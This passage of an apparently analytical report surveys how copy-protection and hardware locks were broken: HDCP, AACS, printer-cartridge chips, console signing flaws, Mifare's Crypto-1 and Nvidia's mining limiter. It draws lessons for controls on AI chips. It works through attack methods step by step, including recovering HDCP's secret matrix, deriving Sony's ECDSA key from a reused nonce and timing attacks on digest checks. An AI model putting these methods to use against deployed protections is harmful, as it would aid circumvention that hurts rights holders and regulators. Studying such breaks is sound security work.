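Intel had meanwhile dropped SGX from its 11th-generation Core processors and their successors, so PCs with those chips can't play 4K discs with PowerDVD (Brinkmann 2022, *Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-Ray playback on PCs*). CyberLink ended 4K disc playback in its current versions after October 2023. People who copied the discs avoided these problems. Copies had been circulating since about 2017, and in February 2024 a user wrote in the forum thread *AACSv2 UHD DRM finally fully cracked?* that hobbyists had keys for individual discs rather than a player's keys. This is close to what the CITP reader had suggested in 2007, and it gives AACS LA no obvious player to revoke.

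### The mathematics of HDCP

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) encrypts a film on the cable between the player and the television, so that nobody can plug in a recorder in place of the television. The first specification, Intel's *High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System*, is dated 17 February 2000.

Any player has to work with any television, so two devices that have never been connected must be able to agree on a secret key. HDCP's licensor starts with a secret table of numbers, the matrix *S*. It is symmetric, so the number in row 1, column 2 equals the one in row 2, column 1. Each device gets a public list of numbers, *v*, and a private list, *u* = *Sv*. The devices exchange their public lists, and each combines the other's public list with its own private one to compute the shared key.

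A small example uses three rows and keeps only the last digit of every result (arithmetic modulo 10):

| *S* | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 |

The player's public list is (1,1,0), so the licensor adds rows 1 and 2 to get its private list, (3,6,8). The television's public list is (0,1,1), so its private list is row 2 plus row 3, or (5,9,11), which becomes (5,9,1). The player multiplies each number in its private list by the matching number in the television's public list and adds the results: 3×0 + 6×1 + 8×1 = 14, which becomes 4. The television calculates 5×1 + 9×1 + 1×0 = 14 and also gets 4. The two results always match because both devices calculate *v*ₐ*Sv*ᵦ, and the order of the devices makes no difference when *S* is symmetric.

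Suppose an attacker extracts the private lists of the player, the television and a third device, whose public list is (1,1,1) and private list is (6,1,4). The third device's private list is the sum of all three rows, and the player's is the sum of the first two. Subtracting gives row 3: (6,1,4) − (3,6,8) = (3,5,6). The attacker can then subtract row 3 from the television's list to get row 2, and row 2 from the player's list to get row 1, which completes the licensor's secret.

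The real matrix has 40 rows and 40 columns, and its entries are 56-bit numbers. Each public list has 20 ones and 20 zeros, so each number in a private list is the sum of 20 matrix entries. Forty devices give 1,600 such equations for the 1,600 entries. The devices' public lists must be independent, because a device whose list is a combination of the others' would add no new information.

*A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues, 2001) described this attack and reported that a desktop computer could solve the equations in seconds. It found that 40 randomly chosen devices were enough about 30% of the time, and 50 were enough 99.9% of the time. An attacker could check whether a set of devices was enough before opening any of them, because every device reveals its public list to whatever it connects to. He might not have to open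 any, because the licensor sold manufacturers 10,000 sets of keys for $16,000.

An attacker who has HDCP's secret matrix can decrypt the traffic between any two devices and create keys for new ones. The licensor can revoke a device's identity, but the attacker can switch to a new one whenever he likes. Crosby and colleagues also described a device that copies the public list of whatever it is connected to and calculates the matching private list. The licensor can't revoke that identity without also revoking the legitimate device it was copied from.

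Intel's designers wanted HDCP to fit in fewer than 10,000 logic gates, the basic elements of a chip, so they invented their own cryptographic method. Crosby and colleagues estimated that standard cryptography would have needed fewer than 30,000 gates. In an earlier note, Crosby had suggested issuing at most 39 public lists in total. That limit would have kept HDCP secure but made it useless for a mass-market product.

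The warning didn't change Hollywood's plans, as CITP Blog's *HDCP Could Have Been Better* (2006) observed five years later. In 2010 somebody posted the matrix online, and Intel confirmed that it was genuine, according to Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*. The poster may have calculated it the way Crosby described or got it from an insider. Although the attack was simple, the matrix didn't appear until nine years after the warning, probably because film pirates didn't need it. They could already copy the compressed film from the disc, which is much easier than recording the far larger stream of uncompressed video on the cable.

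HDCP 2, which Intel's licensing company had introduced before the leak, replaced the matrix with standard cryptography. Each television has its own RSA key pair and a certificate signed by the licensor. The player checks the certificate, picks a random key and encrypts it so that only that television can read it. Extracting keys from any number of televisions doesn't reveal the licensor's signing key, because no television contains it. An attacker therefore can't invent a new identity for a television the licensor has revoked. HDCP 2 also times the television's reply to check that it is nearby, a short-range version of the location checks proposed for AI chips. Cryptography Engineering's *Reposted* (2012) noted that apparently nobody had seriously reviewed the new protocol. No equivalent of the 2010 leak appears to have become public since, but an attacker needs only one unrevoked television's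 key to record a film.

### What revocation achieved

| System | Introduced | Public break | Time | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSS | 1996 | October 1999 | About 3 years | Permanently broken |
| HDCP 1 | 2000 | 2010 | About 10 years | Permanently broken |
| AACS | 2006 | End of 2006 for single films, February 2007 for all discs | Under a year | New keys delay copying |
| BD+ | Autumn 2007 | March 2008 | About 5 months | Copying programs can remove it |
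| AACS 2 | 2015 | About 2017 for single films, 2022 for a player's keys | About 2 years and 7 years | Hobbyists copy discs with keys for each film |

AACS LA has revoked players less often than its elaborate tree might lead one to expect. Van Schaik and colleagues compared the revocation data on a series of discs and found nine small groups of revoked keys, 45 in all, between versions 61 and 70 of the data. The next two versions added one block of 1,000. Each change applied only to discs made afterwards, because nobody can alter a disc already sold.

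Delays still had some value because films earn much of their money soon after release, so a studio benefits if copying programs take a few weeks to handle a new disc. Users of these programs still report waiting for the keys to the newest 4K titles. But a single decrypted copy can circulate indefinitely, and revoking the player that made it doesn't affect the copy.

Revoking many keys also slows attestation. SGX lets a chip attest without revealing which chip it is, so for each revoked signature the chip has to prove that it didn't make that signature. Van Schaik and colleagues measured about 5 milliseconds per proof, so 720,000 revocations would make attestation take an hour for every chip in the affected group. An attacker could cause this by spending about $36 million on that many $50 processors and publishing their keys.

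Revocation could work better for AI chips that need regular licences than it did for films. But it would come too late to stop the owner from using any AI model they had already trained, because they could copy it to other computers as easily as a pirate copies a film.

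## What do printer-cartridge locks show?

Most of the people who broke consoles, pay-TV cards and film discs were hobbyists or risked prosecution. But the companies that copy printer-cartridge chips work openly, exhibiting at trade shows and announcing each success in a press release. Printer makers can change the lock on printers that customers already own.

Printer makers lock cartridges for much the same reason that console makers lock consoles. Lexmark sold laser printers at or below cost and hoped to earn the money back on toner, according to the *Memorandum in Opposition to Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2003), which Static Control Components filed after Lexmark sued it. Other firms, called remanufacturers, refill empty cartridges and typically charge 30 to 50% less. Static Control sells them parts, including chips. The Register (2005) reported that Static Control had 1,300 employees,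 annual sales of $300 million and more than 10,000 customers. If it spent 5% of those sales on research, it would have $15 million a year, enough for 75 projects that each cost the $200,000 estimated for Tarnovsky's attack on the Infineon chip.

### How the lock works

The simplest cartridge chips only store data, such as a serial number and a page count, in a format the manufacturer keeps secret. *Methods of Implementation and Operation of Hardware DRM Protection* (Cybowski, 2022) explains how to work out the format by recording the signals between chip and printer. The attacker prints the same test page several times, sees which values change, and rewrites them so that the printer treats a refilled cartridge as new.

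Better locks use challenge and response, as bank cards do. The printer sends the chip a fresh random number each time and checks the reply, which the chip computes with a secret key. A clone maker therefore needs the key, which is stored in the cartridge chip and, in simpler designs, in the printer too.

The printer's half of the exchange runs in firmware, so the manufacturer can make the check stricter with an update. But genuine cartridges already on sale must still pass, or the update would lock out paying customers. The manufacturer therefore has to give its chips functions that the printers don't use yet, which a clone maker may miss if it has tested its chip only against the current firmware. Sky caught clone cards in a similar way, by broadcasting odd messages that only genuine cards handled correctly. HP, the printer maker best known for updates that block clones, doesn't publish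 how they work, but functions added in advance would explain how an update can reject clones that used to work and still accept old HP chips.

### Lexmark's chip and Static Control's copy

Lexmark sold some toner cartridges at a discount to business customers who agreed to use them once and return them. *Lexmark International, Inc. v. Static Control Components, Inc.* (2004), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, describes how a chip on the cartridge enforced this agreement. The chip and the printer each used SHA-1, a public hash function, to calculate a code from data in the chip's memory, and the printer would not work if the codes differed. The printer also copied from the chip a program that estimated the toner level, and checked that the copy was intact. The program was 37 bytes long in one version and 55 in the other.

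Static Control learned of the chip in about May 2001 and showed its own version at a trade show in October 2002, some 17 months later. Its engineers had identified the hash function, written their own software for the exchange, and copied Lexmark's toner program byte for byte. They must also have found a shortcut to the secret part, but the filing's account of their work, which has passages blacked out, doesn't describe it. The company's advertising boasted that the fastest computer would need years to try every 8-byte combination. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, so a computer testing a billion a second would take up to 585 years.

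Another workaround didn't require the secret. One of the first products for these printers was a large circuit board that connected a used Lexmark chip to the printer, according to RechargEast Magazine (2013). The board used the genuine chip to respond to the printer, much as pay-TV pirates had used the custom chip in a genuine Sky card.

Lexmark sued in December 2002 under copyright law and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which had also worried the Xbox hackers. Two months later a judge ordered Static Control to stop selling the chip. Toner News' *S.C.C.: CHIP COMPLIES WITH JUDGE?* reports that Static Control's lawyers and engineers studied the 53-page order and designed a new chip to comply with it. Toner News' *S.C.C. NEW CHIPS* reports that the new chip had its own software and that Static Control also had a solution for Lexmark's T630 printers. The redesign somewhat weakened Static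 Control's argument in court that a compatible chip had to contain Lexmark's exact bytes.

In October 2004 the appeals court lifted the order. EFF, a digital-rights group that supported Static Control, says the court held that some of Lexmark's software was not creative enough for copyright and that the handshake did not effectively protect the software. Anyone could read both programs straight from the memory chips. The Supreme Court then declined to hear Lexmark's appeal, according to eWeek's *Supreme Court Wont Hear Lexmark Appeal*.

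Lexmark also tried patent law. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the Supreme Court ruled that a company's patent rights in a cartridge end when it sells the cartridge, even if the sale is abroad or the buyer promises not to reuse it. The ruling protects firms that refill genuine cartridges, but it doesn't let anyone make a new chip to a patented design.

These rulings affected how much a company could sensibly spend on an attack. A pay-TV pirate had to recover his costs before the police or the next card swap stopped him, whereas a cartridge company can hire engineers on permanent contracts and use what it learns from one generation of chips on the next. Anyone who sold a device in the United States for defeating export controls on AI chips would presumably face prosecution. A laboratory in China might not, so the legal risk would limit an attacker's budget only in some countries.

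### HP's updates

In September 2016 many HP OfficeJet printers suddenly stopped accepting cheaper cartridges. HP called the cause a "dynamic security feature". HP told the Dutch consumer association that it had started adding the feature to some printers at the end of 2015, often in the factory, according to the association's expert (Reijneveld, 2016, *HP-printer pikt cartridge niet meer*). HP said publicly that the update blocked some cartridges with "cloned security chips", including ones that had worked before.

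HP apologised after an outcry, and its chief operating officer admitted that the company should have been more open (Fortune, 2016). From 12 October owners could install firmware that removed the block. They had to find and download it themselves, although the lock had been installed automatically, according to TechPowerUp's *HP Firmware Update Reverses Non-Original Ink Lock*. BetaNews reported that HP was blocking cartridges again a year later.

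HP has kept issuing ink-blocking updates ever since. Jacobs reports in *HP's ink-blocking firmware may violate new global sustainability rules* that an update of 29 January 2026 affected at least 11 printer models, one of them nearly nine years old. Tricia Judge, who heads a trade group of cartridge remanufacturers, told Ars Technica that only HP repeatedly uses updates this way. She is an opponent of HP, but most of the updates for which the trade press gives dates are HP's.

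### Days for an update, months for a new chip

*Apex chips beat HP's latest firmware update* (The Recycler, 2020) gives a timetable from Apex Microelectronics, a Chinese maker of cartridge chips that is part of the Ninestar group. HP released an update at 5 p.m. on 17 March 2020 that disabled every compatible chip for one family of ink cartridges. Apex noticed on 18 March, had a corrected chip on 19 March, and on 20 March released a way to reprogram clone chips already on finished cartridges. Its customers put the chips in a device that connects to Apex's servers and loads the new data, so they don't have to throw away their stock. The attackers, like HP, could therefore update products they had already made, at least for cartridges still in a warehouse.

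Copying a new chip took much longer than answering an update.

| What the clone makers faced | Lock appeared | Clone makers' answer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexmark T520 and T620 chips | About May 2001 | October 2002 | About 17 months |
| HP chips for the Laser 136w and 179fnw | May 2019 | After nine months of research | About 9 months |
| HP chip for the Laser 408dn | April 2020 | 23 July 2020 | About 3 months |
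| HP chip for the CF289A cartridge | Before May 2020 | November 2021 or later | More than 18 months |
| HP update for 90X and 95X cartridges | 17 March 2020 | 19 March 2020 | 2 days |
| HP update for 63 and 302 cartridges | June 2020 | One maker's existing chips still worked | None |

The nine-month figure comes from RTM World's *Apex First to Market Chip Surprise Solution for HP*, and the three-month figure comes from The Recycler's *Apex introduces latest chip solution* (2020). The 408dn was meant to replace an old Samsung product, so Apex may already have been familiar with a similar chip.

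Nearly all these times come from the clone makers, who have more reason to publicise quick fixes than slow ones. In 2016 Reijneveld expected corrected chips to take at least a few weeks, although two cartridge brands said theirs still worked. HP blocked more chips in about late March 2023, and two weeks later a trade magazine was still asking its readers whether anyone had a solution (The Recycler's *Catching up with firmware updates* (2023)). Two days is therefore probably close to the best case.

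Some clone makers claim that updates don't affect their chips. Chipjet, the company in the last row of the table, calls its chips "anti-upgrade", according to RTM World's *Chipjet Chips Not Affected by HP Firmware Update*. Another maker, Zhono, reported that a later HP update had no effect on its chips, and in early 2015 Static Control was already advertising chips that resisted Lexmark's updates (RTM World's *Static Control Releases More Than 50 Products in First Quarter 2015*). These claims are plausible, because an update can't distinguish a clone by its behaviour if the clone does everything a genuine chip does. But if the clone maker had copied one serial number or key into many chips, the printer maker could still reject that number or key.

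An AI chip company faces the same limit. It can fix its firmware after a sale, but each new check can use only the hardware already in the customer's GPU.

### Stronger chips

HP's best defence so far has been better hardware. A reseller's page, *How to install toner chip on HP CF258A CF258X and CF289A*, promised customers cartridges with clone chips around May 2020. Static Control didn't announce its first cartridges for HP's latest printers until 30 November 2021, and its separate chips, including one for the CF289A, came later still. ENX Magazine's *Static Control Launches W Series Replacement Cartridges* (2021) describes HP's chips as "highly encrypted". Unless a rival was quicker, HP's chip resisted companies that specialise in copying chips for at least a year and a half.

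Encryption may be only part of the explanation. An Australian seller had waited about two years for clone chips for three other HP series and blamed the delay on patents and trademarks covering the chips' code (Ink Hub's *HP 416X Toner chip replacement*). Outsiders could not tell a clone maker that had broken the chip but feared a patent suit from one that had failed to break it.

In the meantime sellers got around the lock, because cryptography can prove that a cartridge has an HP chip but not that its toner came from HP. They shipped toner cartridges without a chip and told customers to move the chip over from the old HP cartridge. The printer then shows the cartridge as empty but keeps printing, and the same chip can be used several times. Ink Hub sold cartridges with used HP chips already fitted, though its supply depended on how many used chips its supplier could find. HP permits reused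 chips. ChannelNews' *HP Blocks Third-Party Printer Ink With Firmware Update* quotes HP's error message, which says that cartridges with "a new or reused HP chip" will work.

No clone maker seems to have explained how it broke the encrypted chips. Cybowski rates custom-designed chips as the hardest to defeat and says they can be attacked by opening the chip or analysing the printer's firmware. For chips with encrypted memory, he also lists side-channel attacks. These ratings are an informed engineer's judgement, because he had no printer with an encrypted chip to test. He notes that companies keep successful methods secret because the knowledge is worth money. But they have to sell the product, so the public learns roughly when a lock was broken.

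### What held HP back

Printer owners have less reason to install updates than console owners, who need them for new games. HP lets owners of most models choose whether to accept each update, and sellers of compatible cartridges encourage customers to be selective. Certified Cartridges' *Update for HP 414A and 414X series* recommends turning off automatic updates and installing new firmware only when the cartridges are already in the printer. That works because an update's block on compatible cartridges may take effect only when the owner changes a cartridge, as The Recycler's *Static chips work after latest HP update* (2020) said of the March 2020 update. By then the clone makers may be selling a corrected chip.

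Owners who allow a firmware update have trouble undoing it. In 2016 Reijneveld wrote that they could in principle return to the old firmware but had no simple way of doing so. In 2026 the Russian magazine Компьютерра called going back almost impossible (*Следующий принтер не будет использовать картриджи, и главная причина — сама HP*).

Courts and regulators have cost HP little. It agreed to pay $1.5 million to settle a class action over the 2016 update, and Italy's competition authority fined it €10 million in 2020. A settlement in 2025 gave customers no money, though HP agreed to keep letting owners of certain models decline the updates. In 2023 the remanufacturers' trade group asked the organisation behind EPEAT, an environmental label for electronics, to remove more than 100 HP printers from its register for locking out cartridges, but the organisation refused. Jacobs reports that stricter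 rules from December 2025 bar certified printers from blocking remanufactured cartridges, but that no printer had yet been certified under them.

HP has found a more effective answer to customers who refuse updates. Its ink subscription, Instant Ink, requires subscribers to set their printers to accept updates automatically. According to Компьютерра, HP's chief executive openly says he wants to turn printing into a subscription. Offline licensing would give an AI chip company a similar hold over its customers. Unlike the chip company's customers, a printer owner can cancel Instant Ink and buy cartridges elsewhere, so HP can't push too hard.

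## Are implementation mistakes the main cause of breaks?

Security engineers often say that attackers bypass cryptography rather than break it, and the history of consoles and discs mostly supports this. Microsoft signed Xbox 360 software with RSA, Sony signed PlayStation 3 software with ECDSA, and the Blu-ray licensor encrypted films with AES. All three products lost their protection, but nobody found a mathematical weakness in RSA, ECDSA or AES. A more precise version of the claim is that attackers almost never broke a standard cipher or signature scheme, but often broke products whose designers had used one badly.

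If implementation mistakes cause most breaks, that is encouraging for AI chips, because a careful company could avoid them and build a control that lasts. But if attackers used those mistakes only because they were the easiest of several ways in, avoiding them would delay a break for less time.

### Four causes

| Cause | What goes wrong | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Weak algorithm | The mathematics fails even when everyone follows the specification | CSS on DVDs |
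| Flawed protocol or key scheme | Secrets are in the wrong places, or a device trusts something it should check | HDCP's matrix, KeeLoq's manufacturer key in every receiver |
| Coding or hardware error | The program or circuit doesn't do what its designers intended | The Switch's boot ROM, EUCLEAK |
| Physical extraction | The attacker reads a secret out of a chip that works as designed | Tarnovsky's needle on the Infineon chip |

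People who blame "implementation mistakes" usually mean coding and hardware errors. Many breaks have more than one cause. Eisenbarth and colleagues extracted KeeLoq's manufacturer key by measuring power use, but the extraction became a class break only because the key scheme put the same key in so many receivers.

The causes also differ between industries. Hackers first got into all six of the newer consoles compared earlier, from the 3DS to the Switch 2, through software or boot ROM errors. Film protection mostly failed because of weak ciphers, bad key schemes or keys left where a PC's owner could find them. A console maker can keep its signing key within the company, so an attacker needs a bug, whereas a film licensor has to put secrets in every player.

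### Sony's repeated number

In December 2010 fail0verflow showed that a mistake in how Sony signed PlayStation 3 software made it possible to calculate Sony's private signing key from the signatures. No console contained this key, so nobody could have extracted it by opening one.

In ECDSA, the signature scheme that EUCLEAK attacked, each signature needs a fresh secret number, *k*. For a file with digest *z* and a private key *d*, the second half of the signature is

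*s* = (*z* + *rd*)/*k* mod *n*

The first half, *r*, depends only on *k* and some public constants, including *n*. Sony used the same *k* repeatedly, and anyone who could read the signatures could notice this because *r* repeated too.

Two such signatures give two equations:

*s*₁ = (*z*₁ + *rd*)/*k* and *s*₂ = (*z*₂ + *rd*)/*k*

Subtracting one from the other removes the private key, which leaves *s*₁ − *s*₂ = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/*k*. The attacker knows everything in this equation except *k*, and once he has *k* he can solve either of the original equations for *d*:

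*k* = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/(*s*₁ − *s*₂)

*d* = (*s*₁*k* − *z*₁)/*r*

In a small example, *n* = 23, so only remainders after division by 23 count. The value of *r* is 11, the digests are 3 and 10, and the matching values of *s* are 16 and 22. Then *k* = (3 − 10)/(16 − 22) = 7/6. Dividing by 6 is the same as multiplying by 4 here, because 6 × 4 = 24, which leaves a remainder of 1. So *k* = 7 × 4 = 28, which leaves a remainder of 5. The private key is *d* = (16 × 5 − 3)/11 = 77/11 = 7. The second signature confirms it, since (10 + 11 × 7)/5 = 87/5, which is 22 in this arithmetic. Real keys are far longer, but a computer does the same calculation instantly.

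The mistake was easy to avoid. The slides by bushing and colleagues include their own signing program, written for the Wii's Homebrew Channel, which reads 30 fresh random bytes for each signature and stops if it gets fewer.

The hackers had got Sony's decryption keys through a different error. The PS3 kept a list of revoked software, and one of its start-up programs copied this list into protected memory. The program read the list's length from the list itself, so a doctored list could overwrite the program's own code. This flaw was in a feature Sony had added to recover from breaks. The group concluded that the chain of start-up checks was now broken on every PS3 sold.

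Other weaknesses came from design decisions, not implementation mistakes. The PS3's hypervisor let the operating system run unsigned code, so PSJailbreak could enable copied games without breaking the hypervisor. A separate, isolated processor core held the decryption keys, but it would decrypt any program for whoever controlled the operating system. Both parts apparently worked as Sony had designed them. A stricter hypervisor would have made the bug that PSJailbreak used much less useful, as the Xbox One's compartments later did for a flaw in an app.

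### Comparisons that went wrong

Nintendo's mistake on the Wii was to compare digests with a function meant for text. To check a signature, the console used Nintendo's public key to turn the signature back into a digest, then compared it with the file's SHA-1 digest. In the C programming language, a zero byte marks the end of a piece of text, so the function stopped comparing at the first zero.

An attacker could therefore submit a signature that was all zeros. Zero raised to any power is zero, so the recovered digest was all zeros too, and the console didn't check the padding that a genuine signature contains. The attacker then needed a file whose digest also began with a zero byte. He could change an unused number in the file and recompute the digest until this happened, which took 256 tries on average. The function then compared two empty pieces of text and reported a match. Finding a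 file to match a full 20-byte digest would have taken about 10⁴⁸ tries. Nintendo corrected the Wii's system software, but the same error was in the start-up code of the 30 million consoles it couldn't repair.

Harrison and colleagues trace a worse series of errors in the original Xbox. The secret start-up program had only 512 bytes, too few for a proper hash function. Microsoft planned to use a cipher in which a change anywhere in the encrypted software would garble everything after it, so the start-up program needed to check only the last 32 bits against a fixed value. Late in the design, Microsoft switched to a cipher without this property but kept the same check. Hackers who had the key could then change anything except the last 32 bits.

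Microsoft's second attempt used the Tiny Encryption Algorithm (TEA) as a hash function, probably because it takes up little space. TEA handles its key in 32-bit pieces, and the Xbox fed it the software in place of a key. In each step, TEA adds one piece to one number and a second piece to another, then combines the sums with exclusive-or. If an attacker flips the top bit of both pieces, only the top bit of each sum flips. Exclusive-or cancels the two flips, so the digest stays the same. Cryptographers had described this property in the 1990s. It does little harm when TEA encrypts data with a random key, but it makes TEA unsafe as a hash. Hackers used it to change the destination of a jump instruction, which sent the processor to their own code.

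When a check failed, the Xbox was supposed to hide its secret code and stop. Microsoft relied on the processor raising a fault when it ran past the highest memory address. A hacker tested this and found that the processor continued at address zero, where he could supply the next instructions. Microsoft could have found the mistake with the same simple test.

The start-up program also ran a list of simple set-up commands stored in ordinary flash memory. It didn't check where the commands came from, but it blocked certain patterns that Microsoft considered dangerous. Hackers bypassed this filter by building up a forbidden command one byte at a time.

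Several of these mistakes happened because Microsoft saved the cost of a custom processor, which left its engineers with 512 bytes and a series of improvised substitutes for standard methods. Whether this counts as bad implementation or as a budget too small for the job is debatable.

### Guessing a digest one byte at a time

The Xbox 360 had 32 kilobytes of boot ROM inside the processor, 64 times as much as the original Xbox, and used it for standard cryptography. But a later stage of start-up contained another bad comparison.

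Hackers wanted to load an old version of the system software that still had the *King Kong* flaw. They could alter the version number that the console compared with its fuses, but this changed a digest that the console also checked. They couldn't compute the new digest without a secret key unique to each console, so they could only write a guess into flash memory and restart.

A 16-byte digest has 256¹⁶ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The Xbox 360 compared the guess with the correct digest one byte at a time and stopped at the first difference, so a guess with the right first byte took about 2,200 microseconds longer to fail. A cheap microcontroller on the circuit board could measure that delay. The attacker tried up to 256 values for the first byte, kept the one that took longest, and then did the same for each remaining byte. Confirming each byte separately took at most 16 × 256 =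 4,096 guesses instead of 256¹⁶, even though the digest itself was as strong as before.

Harrison and colleagues report that the whole process took less than a day. That allows about 21 seconds for each of the 4,096 guesses, including the time to rewrite the flash memory and restart. A programmer can prevent the attack by always comparing all the bytes before answering.

Circuit designers make similar mistakes, since they also write their designs as code. *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* (2026) sorts the bugs that contestants reported into seven classes by root cause. The two largest classes were failures to clear sensitive data after use and exposure of sensitive data. Errors in control logic and in handling faults came next, and the Xbox's missing fault would fit there. Organisers of such contests often plant bugs, so the proportions may not match those in commercial chips.

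### Fifty attacks on circuit boards

The most systematic evidence is a review of circuit-board attacks by Harrison and colleagues, published in 2025 at USENIX Security, a leading academic conference. They examined more than fifty attacks and classified them into six classes by the failure that made each one possible. The table of classifications, in a longer version of the paper, has 39 entries. Some entries cover several attacks, and some belong to more than one class.

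| Class of failure | Entries |
|---|---|
| Not checking that stored code or data is genuine | 14 |
| Letting secrets leave a chip unencrypted | 8 |
| Not checking the identity of another component | 5 |
| Not checking whether data entering a chip has been altered | 8 |
| Not limiting what an untrusted device can do | 5 |
| None, because security architecture can't help | 9 |

Two entries have no definite class. Of the other 37, seven appear only in the last row, including a hidden microphone and a device that destroys a computer with high voltage. At least one failure was preventable in the remaining 30, or 81% of the 37. Harrison and colleagues conclude that sound architecture and careful implementation would stop most of these attacks, and the count supports this conclusion.

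The table by Harrison and colleagues gives much less support to the claim about implementation mistakes. A separate column marks the attacks that they blamed on implementation errors rather than on clearly inadequate architecture. Only ten of the 39 entries are marked, and one more is marked in part. Six of the ten marked entries are for the original Xbox and the Xbox 360, which have ten entries between them. The other 29 entries include only four.

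Most of the remaining products had hardly any defence against someone with access to the board. Voting machines from the early 2000s didn't check their software, and researchers replaced one machine's program with a chess game. The trusted platform module, which PCs use for attestation, records which software the PC has loaded, but this record is reliable only if the module always restarts together with the processor. An attacker can disconnect the shared reset wire, restart the module alone, and feed it the record of an approved PC. The module then signs a false statement with its genuine key. This is a flaw in the protocol, and the attacker doesn't have to extract anything.

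According to Harrison and colleagues, the two Xboxes were the only systems in the review that tried and failed to keep out such attackers with security architecture, apart from some small chips that were broken with voltage glitches. So coding errors were the most common cause of breaks among the few products that had a serious defence. An AI chip with a hardware control would belong to this group, but two consoles from one company are weak evidence of how it would fare.

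Some newer products do have these defences, and attackers now look for mistakes in them. A laptop may keep security data in a flash chip outside the processor, where an attacker could restore an old copy, for example to get more guesses at a login PIN. To prevent this, some flash chips contain a counter that only goes up, and a secret key protects the processor's exchanges with it. *Hello Again* (2026) describes how Winbond's flash chips leak this key, which lets an attacker forge the counter. Intel's way of using the counter made the forgery easier, and AMD's had a flaw that could be exploited even if the flash chip had no weakness. The attack still took considerable work, including a custom circuit board to sit between the chips. An AI chip with an offline licence would need a counter like this too, because otherwise its owner could restore an old copy of the licence and get back the operations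 already used.

### Home-made ciphers

Some products did fail because of their mathematics. The Mifare Classic, a contactless card from the 1990s, used a secret cipher called Crypto-1. The card's maker, now called NXP, sold more than a billion of the cards, and transport operators in London and the Netherlands used them for fares. In December 2007 Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz told a hacker conference in Berlin that they and their colleagues had worked out the cipher by photographing the chip's layers and identifying its logic gates.

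Crypto-1 has a 48-bit key, which allows about 281 trillion possibilities. A machine that tested a billion keys a second would try them all in 78 hours, but the cipher's design allows a much faster attack. The cipher keeps 48 bits in a row and shifts them along by one place at each step. It computes each bit of its output from 20 of them, all in odd-numbered places. Each shift moves the bits in even-numbered places into odd ones, so successive output bits depend alternately on two separate sets of 24 bits. An attacker can search each set largely on its own, with about 17 million possibilities, and then look for a pair that fits together. In 2008 researchers at Radboud University in Nijmegen could recover a key in under a second from one or two exchanges with a card reader. NXP went to court to stop them from publishing and lost.

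Crypto-1, CSS and the original HDCP don't contradict the narrow form of the claim, because none of them was a standard cipher. But all three were used in very widely sold products, so it would be wrong to say that the cryptography always holds. Designers mostly chose these methods to save circuitry or, with CSS, to satisfy export rules. A GPU has billions of transistors, so leaving out AES would save too little circuitry to matter. Weak algorithms are therefore the cause of breaks that AI chip companies can most easily avoid.

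### Is a glitch a mistake?

The answer also depends on whether glitch attacks count as exploiting implementation mistakes. In a glitch attack, the attacker makes the processor run a program incorrectly, though the program itself may be correct. Harrison and colleagues put glitches in the class of unchecked code, but only "insofar as glitching is an implementation error". Two of the ten entries marked as implementation errors are glitch attacks. Without them, eight of the 39 entries count as implementation errors, including five of the ten for the Xboxes.

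Taken far enough, this way of counting makes the claim impossible to refute, because after any break somebody can name a precaution that would have stopped it. A fairer test is whether the designers could have known of an affordable defence when they designed the product. By this test, the reset glitch on the Xbox 360 was a mistake, because Kömmerling and Kuhn had warned in 1999, six years before the console came out, that a glitch could disrupt a check. EUCLEAK is harder to call a mistake, since apparently nobody had attacked that algorithm through a side channel before.

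The original Xbox One is the hardest case for the claim that implementation mistakes are the main cause of breaks. Harrison and colleagues thought that random delays and the removal of timing signals made a stable attack nearly impossible, and the console had both. The Bliss attack is hardly stable, but it works often enough to break the console. Microsoft reportedly left the anti-glitch circuitry switched off, which could be called an implementation mistake, but the company had made a serious effort to secure the console.

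The 2025 paper, published before Bliss, stated that the latest consoles had "no known modchip vulnerabilities". Even then, this was true only of Microsoft's consoles, because modchips for the Nintendo Switch had existed since 2020. The paper's conclusion also said that there were no known tampering attacks on the Xbox One, which is no longer correct for the 2013 model. Harrison and colleagues had cited the Xbox One as evidence that better architecture and implementation had solved the problem. The last version of the Xbox 360 and the later models of the Xbox One still support that claim, though few people now have much reason to attack either.

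### The routes nobody needed

Attackers usually stop when they find a way in, so the record shows which route was easiest but little about the others. If a console has a bug in its browser, hardly anyone will spend months on its silicon. The review of circuit-board attacks is also limited because Harrison and colleagues deliberately left out attacks on the silicon itself, so they could not have found physical extraction to be a common cause.

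Even if coding errors cause most breaks, removing them all may add only a few years of protection. To take invented numbers, suppose attackers need an average of two years to find a usable coding error in a product, ten to develop a glitch, and twenty to extract the key from the silicon, and that each search's chance of success stays constant over time. The yearly rates are then 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, which add up to 0.65. The first break comes after an average of 1/0.65 years, or about 18 months, and a coding error causes it 0.5/0.65 = 77% of the time. If the company removes every coding error, the rate falls to 0.15 and the average time to the first break rises to 6.7 years, a gain of only about five years.

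Attackers sometimes try several routes at once, as they did when Raspberry Pi offered prizes, each worth less than one AI chip, for breaking its RP2350 chip. The five resulting attacks induced faults in the chip or used an ion beam, and none needed a flaw in the cryptography.

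## How have controls on graphics cards and server chips fared?

Nvidia has already tried to stop customers from using its graphics cards to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. In 2020 and 2021 miners bought gaming cards faster than shops could restock them. Miners earn money by computing as many hashes a second as possible, which graphics cards do well. In February 2021 Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 3060, a $329 gaming card that detected Ethereum mining and ran it at about half speed. The limiter became known as Lite Hash Rate (LHR).

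### The mining limiter

Nvidia told journalists that the limiter was "not just a driver thing". Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining* describes a secure handshake between the card's silicon, its firmware and the driver, the software through which the operating system uses the card. The handshake was meant to stop owners from bypassing the limiter by editing the driver.

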